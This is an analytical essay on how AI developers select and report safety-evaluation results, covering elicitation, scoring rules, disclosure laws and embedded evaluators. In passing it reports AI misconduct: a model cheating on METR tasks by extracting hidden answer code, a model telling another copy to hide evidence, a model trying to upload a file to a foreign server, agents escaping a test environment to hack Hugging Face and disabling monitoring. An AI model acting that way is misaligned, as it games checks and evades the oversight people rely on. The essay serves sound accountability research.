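*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documents that accompany models anyone can download. Whether a document discussed safety depended more on who had developed the model than on the model's popularity or technical features. Many documents included a warning that the model might generate harmful content but described no test for it. This pattern suggests that many omissions come from a company's general habits rather than from a decision about each result. However, a company that expects bad results could also make a habit of saying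 little.

### Which version of the model to test

A company makes many versions of a model before releasing one, so a test result may not apply to the version customers use. The Future of Life Institute records that, for both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company released the version it had used in its final round of safety tests.

Testing only the released version can also be misleading. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer. The result then shows how well the refusals work, and the model may still reveal a great deal to someone who gets around them. A company that published only results with such safeguards in place could describe a capable model as harmless without stating anything false. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis of older models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5,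 argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. It found concerning gaps across the industry, although it credited OpenAI with reporting both for o1.

Testing many versions also lets a company report only the most favorable score. The best-documented case concerns rankings of capability rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

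With so many attempts, luck alone can produce a high score. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Similarly, a company that tested several snapshots of a model for a dangerous capability and reported the lowest score would tend to understate that capability. If it reported the highest score instead, testing several snapshots would make the report more cautious. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the company tested and how it chose the result it reported.

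### How much elicitation to use

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to quantify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that companies' practices varied widely. For some cybersecurity challenges, OpenAI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. For tests of whether a model could improve itself, it often allowed only one attempt. For multiple-choice questions about biological risks, it took the model's most common answer across 32 attempts. Anthropic allowed five attempts at its long virology tasks. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention repeated attempts, and three other companies reported no tests.

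The table gives the chance that a model solves a task at least once, assuming that each attempt is independent:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99% |

If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would look weak in a test that allowed one attempt and strong in a test that allowed 12. In practice, extra attempts usually help less than this, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

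Neither number of attempts is right for every danger. A hacker can try an exploit repeatedly and will know at once when it works, so 12 attempts may be too few. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that a step was wrong, so the quality of the first answer matters more. The variation between OpenAI's tests could therefore reflect sensible judgements about different risks. But unless the company fixed the numbers in advance, the variation could also conceal a choice made after seeing the scores.

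Prompts, tools and extra training can affect results as much as the number of attempts, and companies often describe them poorly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how several companies reported their chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on examples of the test material and detailed lists of the elicitation conditions. Without those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a model lacks a capability or its testers didn't try very hard to elicit it. This is strong evidence of incomplete reporting, but not of selection, because the reports had these gaps whatever the results.

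### How to score the results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring choice can change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

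GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same standard setup. It then had to decide what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
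| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same attempts. Each rule for handling cheating has some justification. METR normally counts cheating as failure because the model did not do what the task required, but this can underestimate the ability of a model that might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though this rule seems neutral.

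Under the usual scoring rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. Counting the cheating as success would have made it look like an enormous advance. A company that wanted to sell a coding model would prefer the higher figure, while one that wanted to stay below a danger threshold would prefer the lower figure, 11.3 hours. Either could have published its preferred figure with an accurate description of the method.

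METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement, which is good reporting. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Although METR is an outside evaluator, it based this reassuring conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A company's choice of comparison standard can also affect how dangerous its model looks. According to the Future of Life Institute, one OpenAI test of GPT-5.5 asked three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI set the expert standard at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 people with PhDs. With only 12 people, that standard depends heavily on how two or three of them performed. If OpenAI had used the average expert score instead, the standard would probably have been lower, and the same model would have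 looked more capable and more dangerous.

### What to publish and when

After a company runs and scores a test, it still decides whether to share the result outside the company. A contract can let the company keep that choice even when outsiders do the testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how evaluators could work inside companies, lists as one option a clause that would let the developer block release of the findings but not hide that the review took place.

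A company can also publish late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report was still missing when Fortune published its article a week later. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

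According to Google, test results existed while people were already using the model. This shows that reporting was delayed, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the results were a reason for the delay. A delay also does more harm here than in a journal, because a newer model may replace the old one within months. A report published after most customers have adopted a model comes too late to inform their decision.

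OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose the timing of its external tests relative to internal use. This disclosure exposed OpenAI to criticism that the other companies avoided, though they may have done the same or worse.

When a model misbehaves inside a company, outsiders learn about it only if somebody chooses to tell them. OpenAI reported some incidents of this kind to METR, and METR described them in general terms in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Future of Life Institute says that investigative reporting has also revealed practices that companies had not disclosed. Reporting an incident unprompted is better evidence of a company's openness than confirming one that a journalist has already found, because by then silence would achieve little. Neither kind of disclosure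 shows how many incidents remain undisclosed.

### Models that a company never releases

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that is never released may never have one. The developer's employees may still use that model for months, perhaps to help build the next model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers two ways to report on internally deployed models. A company could add a section about them to the system card of its next release, which would be convenient but could miss uses that did not contribute to that release. It could also publish a separate report at regular intervals, such as every three months, whether or not it had released anything.

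Leaving out unreleased models can bias the record even if every system card is accurate. Suppose a company finishes ten models, shelves three because they failed its safety tests, and publishes cards for the other seven. Readers will see seven models and no failures, although three in ten failed. This resembles the file drawer problem in psychology, except that the unpublished results are the ones that found a danger rather than the ones that found no effect. Shelving the three models would be responsible, but researchers would underestimate how often new models turn out to be dangerous.

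Companies publish some results about models with limited access. Anthropic published its findings about Mythos even though it considered the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. It also reported in the Opus 4.7 system card that the newer model had done worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of biological design. However, those findings made Mythos look exceptionally capable, so Anthropic had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to publish them. They are little evidence of whether a company would be as open about a model it had abandoned because it was uncontrollable.

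### Unfavourable results that companies did publish

Companies have published unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the second most serious level in its framework, and reported that the model had beaten the expert baseline on some knowledge tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that a Google DeepMind model crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though it had not reached the capability level itself. The institute's 2026 index credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its model's tendencies to misbehave.

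The results that OpenAI shared with METR were more embarrassing, and included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents and reported them. But it warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A later report that found little misbehaviour would therefore be hard to interpret, even if the company had left nothing out.

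These cases show that companies don't hide every unwelcome result. They are weaker evidence about how companies handle the results most damaging to their business. OpenAI could still release a model with "High" capability if it added safeguards, and Google DeepMind's early warning did not stop a release. In the drug trials, the results that companies withheld threatened sales. No comparable case is public for AI, so it is unclear how a company would report a finding that ought to stop a profitable launch.

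A company can also publish an unfavourable result in a way that softens it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far others could verify its claims and understated how seriously safety had worsened in some respects. Anthropic had published the figures, so the problem is closer to that of the desvenlafaxine article, which included its null results but gave them little prominence. Simula found similar limitations in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic had disclosed more than either company about whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

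### Whether the reports have become more complete

The longest-running measure of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Taken at face value, these scores show that companies became more open in 2024 and lost nearly all of that gain the next year.

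Changes in the index explain an unknown part of this. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items in 2025 and altered another 36. They made some items stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. All 14 companies scored in 2024 had submitted reports about themselves, and much of that year's rise came from information first published in those reports. Only seven companies submitted one in 2025, and the researchers gathered the information on six others themselves.

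Even so, the fall is probably at least partly real, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The drop from 14 reports to seven is also a decline in openness, however the items are worded. Individual companies' scores fell by very different amounts, though. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

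Only five of the index's 100 items concern risks and how companies test for them. The rest cover other matters, such as training data, energy use and customers. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed tests of their flagship models, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. That fits the finding about chemical and biological tests, and it suggests that a falling total score need not mean that companies are reporting fewer safety tests.

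*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that its completeness scores measure documentation, not the rigour of the test. A company could therefore score well by carefully documenting a test with poor elicitation.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model. They rated each report from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven topics, which included bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

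| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Environmental cost | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Reporting on environmental cost fell steeply. Reporting on bias also fell but recovered in the last quarter, though that quarter covers only 11 models, so it is too early to say the trend has reversed. The developers who released models in 2022 are not the same group as those in 2025, and this changing mix could move the averages, as in economics and psychology. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

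They also found that outside evaluators reported in much more detail than developers, scoring 2.64 on average compared with 0.77. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers found most of the outside evaluations by searching for each topic. An outsider who had not tested for bias, for example, would not be counted, while a developer who had not tested for it would score zero.

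These scores don't measure selectivity, because they record whether a company reported something, not what it had found. The most direct evidence of selectivity comes from Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people who worked for AI developers. One, from a for-profit company, said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate and said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected the business or satisfied a regulation. The first remark describes selective reporting almost exactly, but it is one anonymous person's view of the industry and concerns emissions rather than dangerous capabilities, which companies have different reasons to disclose or hide.

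## Would company safety reporting follow the same course

AI companies now face some of the pressures that drug companies faced before their reporting improved. New reporting laws are arriving in the United States, and in late 2026 AI companies signed the first agreements that let independent researchers work inside the companies. No one has measured a baseline rate of selective reporting in AI, so any forecast of its trend depends on incentives and comparisons with older fields.

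### Reasons to expect a decline

New norms in psychology had to reach many thousands of researchers, most of whom still don't preregister their studies. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so if five or six of them changed their practice, it would affect most of the important reports. Those reports also get more scrutiny than a typical journal article. A psychologist who quietly drops an outcome can expect nobody to check the registry, but rivals, journalists and safety researchers all have reasons to read a new system card closely.

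Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests. Repeating a drug trial takes patients, several years and perhaps $35 million, but someone who doubts a system card can often buy access to the model and run a similar test within days, or run a test the company left out. A company that expects this gains little by hiding a bad result, because hiding it would probably only delay the news.

AI companies also face new legal duties, and outside evaluators are starting to see results that the companies have not published. Drug companies faced similar pressures, but over decades. If publicity and law were what changed drug companies' behaviour, AI companies could change much faster.

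### Retesting by governments and rivals

Government institutes can run tests that ordinary customers can't. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by OpenAI in 2025, describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says that in one test of hacking ability, the UK institute switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the model's underlying capability. With the filters on, a model can look harmless only because it refuses to answer.

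But a test like this needs the company's cooperation, which the company can withdraw. Such tests also carry risks that give companies a defensible reason to restrict access. OpenAI listed the British test among several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations.

Rival companies have the skills to test each other's models and no reason to flatter each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from safety tests they had run on each other's public models. Some testing is less friendly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that the AI company Cohere tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8 in an isolated environment and said the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing.

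Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers, so it had more reason to publish that result than an uneventful one. Rivals therefore report selectively too, but in the opposite direction from the developer. As with rival theories in economics, this may correct the overall impression without making dull results easier to find. Neither rivals nor customers can retest a model that its developer never releases.

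### What the new laws oblige companies to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

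*The RAISE Act* (2026) points out that New York also copied California's wording on transparency reports. Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a company can do this by including the information in a system card. The law therefore makes an existing custom mandatory and sets a deadline for it. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's report, which would probably break such a rule.

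The duty is only to summarise, though. A company that ran 20 tests and did badly on three could write an accurate general summary without listing all 20. Companies may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they record a justification.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that companies must keep the unredacted information for five years. These records could matter more than the public report, as the FDA's files did for drug trials. The AI company would hold its own records, but a state investigator could later demand them and compare them with what the company had published.

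The largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send summaries to New York of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each quarter, so the summaries for the first full quarter would be due by the end of April 2027. This requirement begins to cover models a company never releases. The public may learn little from the summaries, however. When the New York office passes a summary or an incident report to another agency, the document is exempt from the state's public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

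The European Union also relies on a regulator. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, and publish a summary only if it would help assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the European code and California's law, so a strict rule in one place may improve what the company reports elsewhere.

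| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What the company must disclose | To whom | Can bad results stay out of public view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Detailed risk report on each covered model | EU regulator; sometimes a public summary | Yes, though signatories should give them to the regulator |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | Public; incidents to the state | Yes, if the summary isn't misleading |
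| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the state | Yes, if the summary isn't misleading |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus independent audits of compliance | Public, state and auditor | Probably, but an auditor may notice |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Access for independent auditors or evaluators | The auditors or evaluators | Yes |
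| Embedded-evaluator pledges | First projects agreed; voluntary | Internal models, records and staff, on negotiated terms | The evaluators, who then publish reports | Less easily, depending on the contract |

None of the four laws requires a company to publish the result of every safety test it runs. They make it harder to publish nothing or to publish late, and they penalise some misleading statements, but a developer still has room to leave out a particular bad result.

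New York also penalises large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework lists specific tests, a company that skips one could face a fine. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which leave them free to choose their tests later, just as a vague registration leaves a researcher free to choose her outcome.

### Evaluators inside the companies

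In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access." The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

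More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, so the choice didn't clearly meet the second condition.

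The negotiations then turned to what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval over whole reports.

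Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the most generous so far. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for instance, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

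OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of undesirable behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

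Apollo's terms address selective reporting. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

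These terms are better than the arrangement under which OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but they still fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

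Access to messages and staff matters because a test that never reached a draft report leaves few other traces. An evaluator who sees only the records a company selected can check whether they support the company's claims, but may never learn about a test that contradicted those claims.

### Reasons to doubt a decline

The drug comparison may be too optimistic because drugs change slowly. Turner and colleagues could compare older antidepressants with newer ones because the basic question was still whether the drug beat a placebo. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and tests become less useful as models improve, so a company often has an innocent reason to drop a test.

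Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI than in medicine. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Information about training and computing power has commercial value, but it is often relevant to risk too. Even an honest company would therefore redact some of what readers need to judge its claims, which makes dishonest redactions harder to recognise.

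Competition gives companies a reason to disclose less than their rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. No outside body had to approve the change. A company could weaken a voluntary promise to publish test results in the same way.

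Anthropic's revision weakened a promise about what the company would do, but it also expanded public disclosure by making regular risk reports a central part of the policy. That makes the example less discouraging for reporting than it first appears. Still, readers can't count on voluntary reports to continue if publishing them starts to hurt the company.

OpenAI's evaluator programme shows how a company can narrow a promise without formally revising it. The programme came two months after Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that a footnote describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated its worst security incident, until the company fired him. He called the original pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company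 wants to quietly walk back". He may have grievances against OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it may still widen evaluators' access.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration could reduce this discretion because a company would have to name its tests before seeing the results. Machine-learning researchers have discussed the idea for years but have rarely used it. Workshops promoted it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019 and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Also in 2021, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed introducing preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text. In their response, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no change in practice from the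 workshops.

The arguments for reviewing studies before they are run are mostly familiar from psychology. Preregistration separates tests of a hypothesis from exploration, and accepting papers before the results are known protects null results. Early review could also catch flawed methods before anyone pays for an experiment, which matters more as models become expensive to run.

Søgaard and colleagues give an example of what preregistration should prevent. Bob expects one training technique to beat its competitors. It loses on the first three datasets, so he keeps looking until he finds three on which it wins, then reports those. This is the machine-learning version of switching outcomes, and it is easy because public datasets are plentiful and many experiments run quickly.

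The main objection is that machine learning studies have no natural time to register. A medical researcher can register a trial before assigning the first patient to a treatment. An NLP researcher usually works with existing data, so she can run the experiment privately and then register the result as a prediction. Requiring new data for each registered study would prevent this, but few papers introduce a new dataset.

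Critics also argue that much good research begins with curiosity about how a model behaves, without a hypothesis to register. Preregistration could even make publication bias worse. If reviewers still prefer positive results, researchers may register only the ideas they expect to work.

These objections are weaker for company safety tests. A company that asks whether its model can help someone make a weapon already has a definite question. It can also register its tests before training begins, when there is no new model to test. It would need to register the main ones then and label any later additions, because companies test snapshots throughout training, and a list written shortly before release could reflect results they already know.

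They would also need room for exploration. Testers find some of the most important dangers by improvising, and a rule that discouraged this would make models less safe. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that preregistration should let researchers reclassify planned work as exploratory. For safety tests, that would be reasonable only if the planned result were still reported.

The embedded evaluators have taken a step in this direction by stating in advance what they plan to assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Before starting its work at OpenAI, Apollo named four areas to examine, including whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards and whether monitoring would detect the relevant reasoning. It promised two reports that would also list the questions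 it couldn't assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out what the group plans to assess and expects to publish.

Readers will be able to check whether those reports appear and whether they address the announced questions. But naming an area is more like registering a study without a complete analysis plan, and in economics only experiments with complete plans showed less selective reporting. A complete plan for a safety test would specify the model version, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring rule and the result that would count as dangerous.

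### A test that could reveal a trend

With such plans, researchers could measure selective reporting by AI companies much as they measured it in anesthesiology. Suppose several companies together commit to 48 safety evaluations and, for each one, specify in advance which results would be favourable, such as a score below a danger threshold. A year later, an independent reviewer who can see all the results finds that 35 were favourable and 13 unfavourable. The companies published 33 of the favourable results and 7 of the unfavourable ones.

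The odds of publication are 33 ÷ 2, or 16.5, for favourable results and 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.2, for unfavourable ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 85, so the reviewer could be fairly sure that the companies preferred to publish favourable results, but not of how strong that preference was.

Repeating the exercise every year would show whether this preference was weakening. In the invented figures below, the companies get the same mix of results each year but publish more of the unfavourable ones:

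| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results published (of 35) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Unfavourable results published (of 13) | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Odds ratio | 14.1 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Favourable share of published results | 83% | 80% | 77% | 75% |

The models did equally well on the tests every year, and the share of favourable results fell from 83% to 75% because the companies became more honest. Someone without the advance list and the unpublished results would see only the last row and could conclude that the models had become more dangerous. If the companies instead started to hide more unfavourable results, their published record would suggest that the models were getting safer.

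The list alone would not be enough, because it would show that eight results were missing in the first year but not whether they were favourable. The companies could have published every unfavourable result, if all eight were favourable, or fewer than half of the unfavourable results, if all eight were unfavourable. Either someone independent has to see the missing results, or the companies must be required to publish everything on the list, so that any omission is a breach regardless of the result.

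Even the large improvement in the table would be hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing the first year with the fourth gives a p-value of about .27. The reviewer would need about 300 evaluations in each year, or roughly 34 from each of nine companies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. The required number would be higher in practice because results from the same company aren't independent. A single firm's change of policy could produce most of the trend, just as one drug accounted for much of the improvement in antidepressant reporting.

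Companies could also manipulate the measure. They could list many easy tests, or elicit a model's abilities so poorly that the result was favourable. They could fail a test, add a safeguard, pass on the second attempt and publish only the pass. The reviewer would have to count the first result separately to prevent this. If the list covered only released models, a company could remove a bad result by shelving the model, so the commitment would have to apply to unreleased models too.

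### Where the disagreement lies

People who expect a decline tend to think that companies can list their important tests in advance. Safety frameworks already describe how a company will assess the worst risks, and New York will penalise companies that don't follow theirs. Sceptics can reply that engineers run a great many informal checks, and that a company could leave a worrying one off the list. A workable list would probably cover only the tests a company relies on when deciding whether to release or use a model. Evaluators embedded in a company could help settle the dispute by searching its internal records for serious tests missing from the list.

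There is more evidence on whether outsiders can see unpublished results. METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version with five passages that were left out of the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider can therefore check what a company removed from a document. These reviews provide less evidence about tests that were never in the document. METR's new access at Anthropic should make such tests easier to find.

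Reviewers with access also need enough time. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated spent a total of six days on-site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A reviewer in that position could easily miss an unpublished test even if the company had hidden nothing.

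The cost of leaving out a result is uncertain. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest of these companies, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company worried about losing a profitable launch might accept that. The cost will also depend heavily on enforcement. The FDA never collected a fine for missing trial results, but New York's attorney general has announced a unit dedicated to AI.

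A lawsuit could cost far more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safety precautions. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

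The case could lead companies to disclose more or less. If OpenAI loses because it made misleading claims or withheld records, selective reporting will look riskier to every AI company. But Bonta's complaint also relies on problems that OpenAI disclosed itself, including its discovery that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. If those disclosures prove to be the most damaging evidence, company lawyers may advise publishing less.
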